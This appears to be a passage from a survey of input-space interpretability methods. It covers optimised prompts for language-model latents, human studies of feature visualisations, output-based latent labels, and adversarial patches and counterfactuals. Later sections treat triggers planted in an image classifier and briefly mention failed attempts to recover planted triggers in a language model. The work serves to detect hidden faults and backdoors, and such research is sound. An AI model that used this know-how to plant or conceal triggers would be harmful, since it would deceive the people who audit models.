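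In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) give a more practical reason to want fluent prompts. They are looking for contexts that could change a model's behaviour after release, and users are more likely to write fluent text than fragments. They also argue that fluent prompts are more likely to reveal general patterns. Their benchmark includes 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. For each method, they count only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because lower values often indicate repeated words and prompts with higher values are clearly not fluent. On a small set of examples, human ratings of fluency had a correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy.

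EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in this test, but Cardoso and colleagues found that it did so on only 36.8%. The results probably differ mainly because of the scoring. Most of GCG's prompts in this test fell outside the permitted range, so their activations didn't count. The results can both be right, since GCG often finds stronger prompts overall, while EPO finds stronger ones among those that pass a fluency test.

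Graham and colleagues also tried two ways of making EPO's prompts more fluent. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. The other, EPO-Inpainting, periodically freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, along with some others chosen at random, and a second language model fills in the rest. This lets several tokens change together, unlike single-token swaps. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than ordinary EPO on 60% of latents, and the GPT-4o version did so on 57%.

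Some of the resulting prompts corrected earlier descriptions of latents. The strongest dataset examples for one latent were mostly about recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts activated it more strongly by naming famous people from the past. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, had a misleading description of another latent. Prompts that GPT-4o wrote to fit that description activated the latent only weakly, while EPO's prompts showed that it mainly responds to the digit "1".

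A prompt can pass the fluency test and still make little sense. In a separate task, Graham and colleagues used EPO to rewrite one sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that experts would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" more probable, but in the sense of a skin condition. The prompt shows that medical words affect the prediction, but not what leads the model to describe a policy as reckless. Their attempts to recover planted triggers were mostly unsuccessful.

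### Reading an optimised prompt

Cardoso and colleagues also used ADAPT to activate two latents at once. One of them responds to text about the Marvel superhero films, and the other to text about magnets. If $a$ and $b$ are the two activations, the objective is

$$\big(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\big)^{10}$$

A plain sum would score activations of 10 and 0 the same as activations of 5 and 5. Under this formula, 10 and 0 score 10, while 5 and 5 score 5,120. The search therefore strongly favours inputs that activate both latents.

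It produced the prompt "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". "Stark" seems to refer to Tony Stark, Marvel's Iron Man, and "magnet" seems to activate the other latent. The words "first unveiled as the" could come from an article about a film or an invention. "Times aanki" has no clear connection with either topic.

ADAPT measures both activations at the last token of the prompt, here "the". That token has nothing to do with films or magnets, so the latents must be responding to the words before it, which they can do because both are sensitive to the topic of a whole passage. When Cardoso and colleagues paired the Marvel latent with one that responds to words like "bit" and "little", the prompt mentioned the Avengers and ended with "bits". The search often fails when two latents each need a particular word in the same place.

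Knowing the two topics in advance makes the obvious reading of the magnet prompt easy to accept. Someone who saw only the words might not think of Marvel. "Stark" is also an English adjective and the German word for "strong", so it could conceivably help activate the magnet latent.

Thompson and colleagues use a check that could settle this. They try 32 replacement tokens at each position in a prompt and record how far the activation falls. If replacing "Stark" with an ordinary surname lowered only the Marvel latent's activation, the obvious reading would probably be right. If it lowered both latents' activations, the word would be helping to activate both.

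The same check could show whether "times aanki" does anything. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2025) studied unintelligible machine-generated prompts in six language models and found that a small but consistent share of the tokens before the last one could be removed. These tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill a fixed number of places. The paper looked at the text the models generated, not at latents, but ADAPT also aims for a fixed length, so "times aanki" might be meaningless padding too.

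## Can people read input-space probes better than internal activations?

People can find a picture or a prompt easy to understand and still misjudge what the network will do. In several experiments, optimised images often helped people predict a network's responses, but dataset examples helped at least as much. Newer methods can also describe some activations in words, so inputs are no longer the only thing people can read.

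### The argument for reading inputs

The argument for inputs is that people have spent their lives interpreting images and text, and can apply the same skills to a feature visualisation. By contrast, if the 412th number in a layer's activations rises from 0.3 to 4.1, a researcher learns little about the network until somebody works out what that unit responds to. Researchers can also edit an input and run it through the network again. If they think a unit responds to fur, they can remove the fur from the picture and see whether the activation falls.

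Some researchers also argue that methods that only change inputs and observe outputs should still work if engineers replace today's networks with a different design, while tools built around particular internal parts might not. The input-output methods don't depend on what happens inside the network.

This last argument applies to fewer methods than it seems to. Most of the searches in the earlier sections need gradients, so they rely on access to the network's internals. Methods that read activations can also work on many architectures. Generality also limits what a method can show, because few useful statements hold for every system that turns inputs into outputs.

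Experiments on inputs can also be misleadingly local. The score $2\max(x_1, 0) - x_2$ from the first section does not change when $x_1$ moves slightly around −1, so someone who tested only those changes would conclude that the network ignores $x_1$. Someone who could see the ReLU unit would know that $x_1$ matters when it is positive.

The argument for inputs therefore shows that people can look at a probe's result and test their ideas about it, but not that they form the right ideas. Finding out whether they do requires experiments on people.

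### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict how units in GoogLeNet respond to new photographs. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. One photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, so guessing would be right half the time.

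Borowski and colleagues used feature visualisations, made with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method, as the reference images in some trials and dataset examples in others. Ten participants chose the right photograph 82% of the time with the feature visualisations and 92% of the time with the dataset examples. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with the dataset examples and took about 3.7 seconds less. The researchers had included the dataset examples only as a baseline and were surprised by the result.

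A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and kind of reference images.

| Reference images | Optimised images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strongest | 64% | 73% |

The score for optimised images fell by 10 points between two versions of the same test, while the score for dataset examples barely changed. There were so few participants that the exact gap between the two scores is uncertain, but dataset examples scored higher in every arrangement the researchers tried.

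People who knew convolutional networks or feature visualisation did not do significantly better than people who didn't. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked units at random or for their clear visualisations, which counts against the suspicion that published pictures are unusually readable. Participants disagreed about how intuitive the optimised images were, and a few said they were exhausting to interpret.

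Borowski and colleagues designed the task to produce the best performance possible. Most photographs would activate a unit only moderately, and people would probably find those harder to tell apart. The researchers also anticipated the objection that dataset examples have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too, and replied that people mainly want to understand how networks respond to natural inputs. That is a fair reply for a classifier in ordinary use, but the experiment doesn't show which kind of image would better help someone predict a unit's response to an input unlike anything in the dataset.

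### Right answers without understanding

Participants in a test like this can succeed without knowing what a unit detects. If all the weakly activating images show fields of maize and one of the two photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the right answer.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut matters. They took trials from a larger study with the same design, *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), and replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 units and 53.6% on units from a ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

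The shortcut probably inflated some of the scores in Borowski's study, where three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. But the shortcut can't explain the whole advantage of dataset examples, which still led by 73% to 64% when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

The shortcut matters more for comparisons between networks. The 2023 study covered 80 units from each of nine networks and concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues argue that the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve. Measured as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score,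 the two are nearly equal, at 57.5% and 56.9%, so this test probably can't rank them.

### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Supporters of feature visualisation have a good reason to expect optimised images to be more informative than dataset examples. Dog eyes almost always appear with dog faces in photographs, so photographs alone may not show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the face. An optimised image could in principle contain only the part that the unit responds to.

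Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task in which this advantage should help (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different place. One square lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other kept it as high as possible. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and had to choose the copy that activated it more. For example, someone who knew that a unit responds to eyes could pick the copy in which the eyes were still visible.

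The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 50 to each of five conditions. People who saw optimised images were right 68% of the time. Those who saw dataset examples, alone or mixed with optimised images, scored 66% or 67%. People who saw no reference images still scored 60%. They may have used general strategies, such as assuming that a square over blue sky makes little difference.

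In the remaining condition, the reference images were dataset examples with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most. These images showed participants where the relevant feature was, but participants scored no higher than in the other conditions. The two first authors also took the test and performed at a similar level. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that optimised images isolate causes better than photographs do, but it might have missed a modest advantage. Since even the blurred images didn't raise scores, the task is probably insensitive to smaller differences between reference images.

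Fel and colleagues used a version of this task to test MACO, their method for optimising phases while keeping natural amplitudes. In a pilot with 42 people, they placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had, but tested units from the output layer. Participants who saw no visualisations chose correctly 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

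The main study analysed data from 174 of its 191 participants, excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes in each of three networks. One group saw no visualisations, one saw images from the Fourier method, and two saw MACO's images, one with and one without the transparency that hides unimportant areas.

Fel and colleagues report the results as changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. MACO images raised the log-odds by 0.69 with transparency and 0.92 without it, compared with no images. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right about 75% and 79% of the time, respectively. The Fourier images would raise the same person's score to about 66%, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

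MACO's images clearly helped, so the weak results for the older method don't apply to all feature visualisation. However, the units stood for familiar classes such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "hot dog", so someone who recognised broccoli in the optimised image only had to find the broccoli in the photograph. A hidden unit may not stand for anything so easy to name. The study also had no group that saw dataset examples, so it can't show whether MACO's images help more than dataset examples do.

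### Feeling certain and being right

Colin and colleagues removed the choice between two images. They gave each participant a MACO image of a sparse autoencoder latent, nine dataset examples, and heatmaps showing where the latent was active in those examples. Some participants then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph, and others described the latent in their own words.

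For the clicking task, the researchers compared the chosen spot with a heatmap of the latent's estimated activity across the new photograph. A score of 50 means the activity at that spot was average for the image, and 100 means it was at its peak. For the description task, they measured, among other things, how similar different people's descriptions were.

The study tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from unlabelled images, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

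| Network | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The DINOv2 results are the clearest evidence that researchers shouldn't rely on a result seeming readable. Participants were more confident about DINOv2's latents than about any other network's, but their clicks were the least accurate and they agreed with one another least.

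The four general-purpose networks all scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of matching size. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor performance on two other visual tasks predicted the scores. People did better on networks whose latents respond to small, confined areas. The correlation between this property and the clicking scores was 0.91, but it is based on only six networks and could easily change with more. The comparison between supervised and general-purpose training also depends largely on ViT-B, since the smaller supervised network, ViT-S, scored about the same as DINOv3 and CLIP.

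Because every participant saw the optimised image, the dataset examples and the heatmaps together, the study can't show how much the optimised image contributed. But it shows that results can vary considerably between networks even when people have the same three aids, so the readability of a feature visualisation depends partly on the network it describes.

### Can people make sense of adversarial images?

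People may have some sense of how a network will classify an adversarial example, even though the example gives them almost nothing to read. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to adversarial images. Across eight experiments, participants picked the machine's label over the alternatives more often than chance. Some of the images were nonsense patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, so not all of them fit the definition of an adversarial example used here.

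Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed this conclusion in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They reanalysed the data and ran five more experiments. They found that the agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than it had seemed, and that it depended on the images and the design of the experiment. For some well-known ways of generating adversarial images, they found no agreement. The objection is serious because a choice between two labels is easy if one is obviously wrong.

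In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People tended to favour the version altered to make a network classify it as a cat. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from ordinary networks had almost no effect on the categories people reported. The two findings are compatible because a direct comparison of two images can reveal a leaning too slight to make somebody call a dog a cat.

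So people are at least slightly sensitive to these perturbations, but this falls far short of being able to read them. A participant who leans towards "cat" may not know which pattern caused this, and a researcher needs to know the pattern to learn what the network used.

### Activation-based methods also use inputs

Researchers rarely read raw activations, so the comparison between inputs and activations is not clear-cut. To study a latent in a language model, they typically run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most, and ask another language model to describe what the passages have in common, which means the latent's label is a description of inputs.

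Researchers find dataset examples by recording activations on existing images, without changing or constructing any. Borowski's 92% result therefore supports the claim that inputs make good labels for activations, but it counts against the claim that a search can construct better labels than existing images.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, labelled latents and neurons by their effect on a model's output instead. Their cheaper method uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which a language model applies to its final layer to give every token a score. They apply it directly to a latent's direction $v$:

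$$w = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling step that the model normally performs first. The highest entries in $w$ belong to the tokens that the latent promotes most. The other method runs the model on 32 short passages, sets the latent to a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description.

A description based only on a latent's inputs can miss its effect on the output. For example, one latent is active on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words connected with war, which suggests that it handles phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A prompt optimised to activate this latent might contain only business language.

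Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent or neuron, according to its description, and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. On neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating text passed 85.6% of the time, while those from the two output-based methods passed 71.2% and 74% of the time.

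To test how well a description matched a latent's effect on output, the researchers amplified that latent and two others in turn, and a language model picked which of the three sets of generated text fit the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The output-based methods usually did better than descriptions based on activating text. For latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates), they scored 56.5% and 54.9%, compared with 49.2% for descriptions based on activating text. Combinations of the methods generally did best on both tests.

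The researchers also used the output-based labels, which came from reading the inside of the network, to construct inputs. They sampled 1,850 Gemma latents that a public catalogue listed as "dead" because no text in its dataset activated them. Prompts based on the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in another type of layer. Most of the successful prompts contained just a start marker and one token.

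### The two ends of a latent

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how often the text that activates a latent differs in meaning from the words the latent promotes. In their example, a latent responds to "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The activating text and promoted words differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents that had reliable descriptions of both.

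That figure depends heavily on judgements by language models. To check the scores, Liu and colleagues had a second model repeat the judgements. It agreed on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about outputs and 80.4% of those about the connection between the two ends. Two researchers also rated the connections for 40 latents and agreed with the automatic pass-or-fail decisions 95.0% and 92.5% of the time. Evidence from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding. They compared two descriptions of each of 100 latents by hand, one based on activating text and one on promoted tokens, and found that only 41% of the pairs were similar.

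If most latents are like this, even a readable optimised prompt will often mislead readers about what a latent does. A search that maximises the cat latent might return a fluent sentence about kittens. The reader would correctly predict which texts activate the latent, but could easily miss that amplifying it makes the model more affectionate. Optimising a final score avoids this problem because the score is an output, but it doesn't show which internal parts were involved.

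Liu and colleagues also provide one of the few comparisons between constructed inputs and dataset examples for text. Their automated system can put every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record how strongly the latent responds. The system described 100 latents based on either these short inputs or dataset examples, then refined the descriptions through further tests. It scored each description from 0 to 100 for how well it predicted which texts would activate the latent and which similar texts would not.

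| Starting evidence | First description | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | 82.1 | 91.4 |
| Constructed short inputs | 72.7 | 88.5 |

Dataset examples did better again, but by only 3 points after refinement, and the short inputs don't require searching a large corpus. The reader in this test was a language model, which can run dozens of follow-up experiments without getting tired, so a person might do worse with either kind of evidence.

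### Putting activations into words

Labels like these describe one latent at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's whole activation at one point in a text into a ranked list of words. The tool, called the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activation would affect what the model writes at that point or later. It averages this effect over many contexts:

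$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{words}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average is taken over a thousand prompts. Activation maximisation uses gradients to work back from an activation to the input, whereas the Jacobian lens uses them to work forward to the output.

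In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on evaluating $3^2 - 2$. The model wrote only the copied sentence. At one point in that sentence, the lens listed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven", though neither number appears in the prompt or the output. Someone studying the model by changing its inputs could test whether it calculates 9 on the way to 7, but would first have to think of that possibility.

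The lens also weakens the argument that inputs are special because a researcher can feed them back into the network. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, the lens listed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. They then replaced the model's internal direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and it answered "Rugby". Over many such swaps, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. So researchers can test claims about activations by experiment too. Inputs keep a smaller advantage, because the network could actually receive an edited input, while an edited activation might be one that no input would produce.

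The words cover only part of what happens in the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly uninterpretable. The basic version of the lens can only name concepts that fit in a single token. Even in the layers where it works well, a few of these word directions together never account for more than 10% of an activation's variance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' labels similarly work poorly for latents with no natural expression in words, such as those that track a token's position. An optimised image or prompt can at least show an example of something that has no name.

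A ranked list of words can also be interpreted in more than one way. Someone who has read the instruction will naturally connect "nine" and "seven" with the calculation, and the "Stark magnet" prompt had the same problem. The swaps show that particular words affect the model's answers, but not that a person given an unfamiliar list would find the right explanation.

### A direct comparison

None of these experiments had one group of people predict a network's behaviour from optimised inputs and another group predict the same network's behaviour from activation readouts. Borowski's participants compared two kinds of input. Colin's participants saw several aids at once. The raters in the ADAPT study compared optimised prompts with one another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues come closest by comparing labels based on activating inputs with labels based on effects on outputs. But their inputs were dataset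 examples, not optimised ones, and their main tests used language models instead of human readers.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that optimised inputs are easier to read than activations well only when the activations have no labels. When the activations are labelled, the existing evidence doesn't favour optimised inputs. Dataset examples did better than optimised inputs in the most direct tests with photographs, and no experiment here tested how well people could make predictions using words that a tool had extracted from activations.

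The case for optimised inputs is stronger when the dataset contains no good example, as with the latent for famous people in the previous section. Borowski's task couldn't have detected such an advantage, because the correct answers and the dataset examples came from the same collection of photographs.

A fair comparison would use the same latents for every group and include a group with no help, since unaided people scored 60% in one of the tests above and 83% in another. It would also have to test two kinds of prediction, because testing only one would largely determine which method did better. Optimised inputs should help most with predicting which new inputs activate a latent, while words from the output side should help most with predicting what the model does when the latent is active.

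## Can input-space probes find faults nobody knew about?

Dataset examples can only show how a network responds to what the dataset contains. If no photograph in a collection shows a bee next to a traffic light, the collection can't show how a classifier would respond to that scene. Finding such a fault requires constructing an input that triggers it. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is also a constructed input, but people can't predict where else its pattern will cause errors if they can't name it. Researchers have therefore tried to limit the search to changes that people can name, such as adding an object or altering a background.

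### Patches from an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an image generator to limit the search. They were inspired by the ringlet butterfly, whose eye-like wing spots startle predators. The spots work on many predators and from many angles, and anyone can describe them. The researchers wanted patterns with the same properties that would fool a classifier, and called them feature-level adversaries. These patterns visibly change the image, but a person would still give it the original label.

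They added a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations inside one layer of BigGAN, an existing image generator, used the resulting picture as a small patch, and pasted it into photographs. The search looks for

$$\arg\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch into photograph $x$ at location $l$, after a random transformation $t$ such as a blur or rotation. The patch covers a sixteenth of the image. $L$ falls as the classifier $C$ becomes more confident in the target class, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Because the objective averages over many photographs, locations and transformations, a pattern that works on only one photograph scores badly.

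A search like this could succeed by simply drawing the target class. If it pasted a fly into a picture of a bee, the answer "fly" wouldn't really be a fault. Casper and colleagues therefore added optional terms that reward a patch for looking realistic and for resembling some definite class other than the target. These terms didn't always work. One patch with the target class "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, but its colours and markings also resembled a pufferfish's.

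The patches did more than imitate the target. When the researchers pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class instead of the patches, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. They also printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. In these photographs, the average confidence in the target class was 31%, with wide variation.

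### A bee and a traffic light

A patch can look like something and still work for another reason, because the search may have hidden a faint pattern in it. Casper and colleagues tested for this with what they call a copy/paste attack:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as "bee" and "fly".
2. Generate several patches that make the network mistake photographs of bees for flies.
3. Look through the patches for a motif that resembles a real object.
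4. Paste an ordinary photograph of that object into photographs of bees, and check whether the answer changes to "fly".

The bee patches contained brightly coloured circles like those of a traffic light, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph. The network's label changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. No search had optimised the traffic light's pixels against this network, so the result supports the researchers' interpretation of the patches, that the network misclassifies a bee with coloured balls as a fly.

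Those two figures are confidences on a single photograph, not a success rate. The researchers tried up to ten pictures of natural objects for this attack, and displayed the six of 50 bee photographs on which pasting had the largest effect. The example proves that the fault exists but doesn't show how often a traffic light would trigger it. A useful control would be to cover the same part of the photograph with an unrelated object, since hiding part of a bee could make it harder to recognise.

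Activation maximisation would probably have missed this fault. When the researchers optimised images for the "fly" logit, they found little that looked like a traffic light. A search that starts from noise can raise the logit by adding fly features, without using an association that matters only when a bee is already in the picture. They found the same with elephants. Their patches suggested that adding a blue object would make the network label an Indian elephant as an African one, but the images optimised for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

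### Searching a library of real pictures

A person still had to look at the patches and think of a traffic light. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) automated this step with SNAFUE, a method described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. For a given source class and target class, SNAFUE generates ten synthetic patches. It runs these and 265,457 real pictures through the classifier and records the activations in the layer before the logits. It discards any real picture for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely answers, then keeps the 300 whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. It pastes each of these pictures at random places in 50 photographs of the source class and selects the ten pictures that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target class.

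SNAFUE found working pictures for all nine of the earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most readily confused it with. They defined a picture's success rate as the share of source photographs that the network assigned to the target class with the picture pasted in, minus the share it assigned to that class without the picture.

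| Pictures pasted in | Share with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|
| Similar classes, all 50,000 selected pictures | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, best picture for each pair | 19% |
| Similar classes, pieces of real target-class photographs | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic objects, all 1,000 selected pictures | 0.1% |

The third row is a control that used pieces of the target class itself, with the same amount of screening. These passed the 50% mark only about one and a half times as often as SNAFUE's pictures, so some of the false associations are nearly as strong as genuine resemblance. The rates are probably a little too high, because the researchers selected the pictures by their effect on the same 50 validation photographs per class.

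Many of the faults are easy to describe. A cat in the image makes the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and a young child makes it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these mistakes to biases in the training photographs. Other faults seem to come from how the network represents shapes and colours. For example, black and white birds make it mistake a great white shark for a killer whale.

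For the last row of the table, the researchers looked for pictures that make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs, because cars need to detect pedestrians. Only one of the 1,000 pictures worked on at least half the photographs, although 87 of the 100 pairs had a picture that worked at least once. Strong faults between unrelated classes may be rare, or SNAFUE may be bad at finding them. It can only find objects in its library, and some of the picture sets it returned had no obvious common theme.

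### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

Pasting adds an object in one place. A counterfactual can alter anything in the image, provided that a person can see and name the difference. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, want an image that the classifier confidently assigns to the desired class, that looks plausible, and that stays close to the original. These requirements fit the template from the first section:

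$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; L(f(x), t) + \lambda\, d(x, x_0) - \mu \log p(x)$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives the target class $t$ a high probability, the second penalises distance from the original image $x_0$, and the third penalises images that are improbable as photographs.

A diffusion model can take care of the third term. It learns to remove noise from images, so a program can add noise to the original photograph and let the model clean it up over many small steps. With less noise, more of the original survives. The classifier steers the steps. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes an image more probable among images of class $t$ is the sum of two gradients:

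$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid t) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(t \mid x)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first, and the classifier supplies the second. At each step, the program can estimate the finished image, calculate the classifier's gradient at that estimate, and move the picture slightly towards the target class before removing more noise.

The second gradient is also the weak point, because following an ordinary classifier's noisy gradient may produce an adversarial perturbation instead of a visible change. Some methods have added an adversarially trained network to help, but the resulting picture then partly reflects that network. Luu and colleagues use the ordinary classifier without this extra network. They use heatmap methods to choose the region to change, discard parts of the classifier's gradient, and use a diffusion model to turn the rest into a realistic edit.

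A counterfactual can reveal that a classifier relies on the background. Suppose a classifier scores "cow" as $f = x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$, where $x_1$ measures how cow-like the animal looks and $x_2$ how green the background is. A cow in a meadow has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a score of 2. To bring the score to zero, $x_1$ alone would have to fall by 2, but $x_2$ alone would have to fall by only 1. The closest counterfactual that changes a single feature therefore shows the same cow without the grass. If the search could change both features, the smallest change would lower $x_1$ by 0.4 and $x_2$ by 0.8, and a viewer might not notice which mattered more.

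*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends generating a diverse set of sparse counterfactuals for every image, each ideally changing only one concept. In the cow example, a second counterfactual that had to leave the grass unchanged would show that the classifier also uses the animal.

The diffusion model can mislead a viewer by adding changes that don't affect the classifier's answer. If people in its training portraits tend to narrow their eyes when they smile, a counterfactual from "not smiling" to "smiling" may narrow the eyes even though the classifier uses only the mouth. The copy/paste test suggests making each change separately to see which one alters the answer.

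*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) applies the approach to networks that predict a number instead of a class. It tests the approach on an artificial dataset and on celebrity portraits, and presents examples in which the counterfactuals expose spurious correlations. Examples can show that a method is able to find such a fault, but not how often it does, or how often a viewer would see a fault that isn't there.

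### Twelve planted triggers

Nobody has a complete list of a network's natural faults to check a method against. In the published version of *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in a ResNet50 so that they would know what a method should find. They continued training the network on ImageNet photographs, a few of which they had altered or mislabelled, until a trigger in an image often made it predict a chosen class.

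Four triggers are patches, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Four are styles, such as redrawing the whole photograph in the texture of elephant skin, which makes it answer "ice cream". The other four are natural features, for which the researchers changed only the labels of photographs that already contained a certain object. For example, they labelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada". The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images and the styles on 82% to 100%, but the natural features worked on only 31% to 43%. Half of the patches and styles work only on images from one source class.

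The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools, which produce a heatmap of the areas that influenced an answer. They ran the tools on 100 images that contained a patch trigger and measured the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's true location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. In their 2023 preprint, Casper and colleagues concluded that 15 of the 16 tools failed to beat the edge detector consistently. The published version is milder and notes that five of those 15 did modestly better on average. In both versions, the only tool that consistently beat the edge detector was occlusion, an input-space probe that covers parts of the image in turn and records how the score changes.

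The test penalises a tool that highlights only the decisive part of a trigger. The patch fills about 8% of the image, so a heatmap that marked exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else, perhaps the smiley's eyes and mouth, would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the patch. But this doesn't excuse a tool that does worse than an edge detector, and real users wouldn't have images containing the trigger.

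### What people recognised

The researchers then tested nine methods that construct inputs without any example of the trigger. Seven came from earlier work: TABOR, a tool for reconstructing planted triggers; the adversarial patch method, which optimises a patch's pixels directly; the generator method from 2021; and four versions of feature visualisation. These four versions targeted either the logit of the forced class or ten inner units that strongly affect it, and built images either from Fourier waves or with a small pattern-drawing network called a CPPN. The researchers added SNAFUE and a variant of the generator method that retrains the generator itself, so that it can produce many different patches.

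For each trigger, participants saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own 100 participants, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods. The table shows the average score for each kind of trigger.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
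| Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, logit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, logit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, perturbed | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

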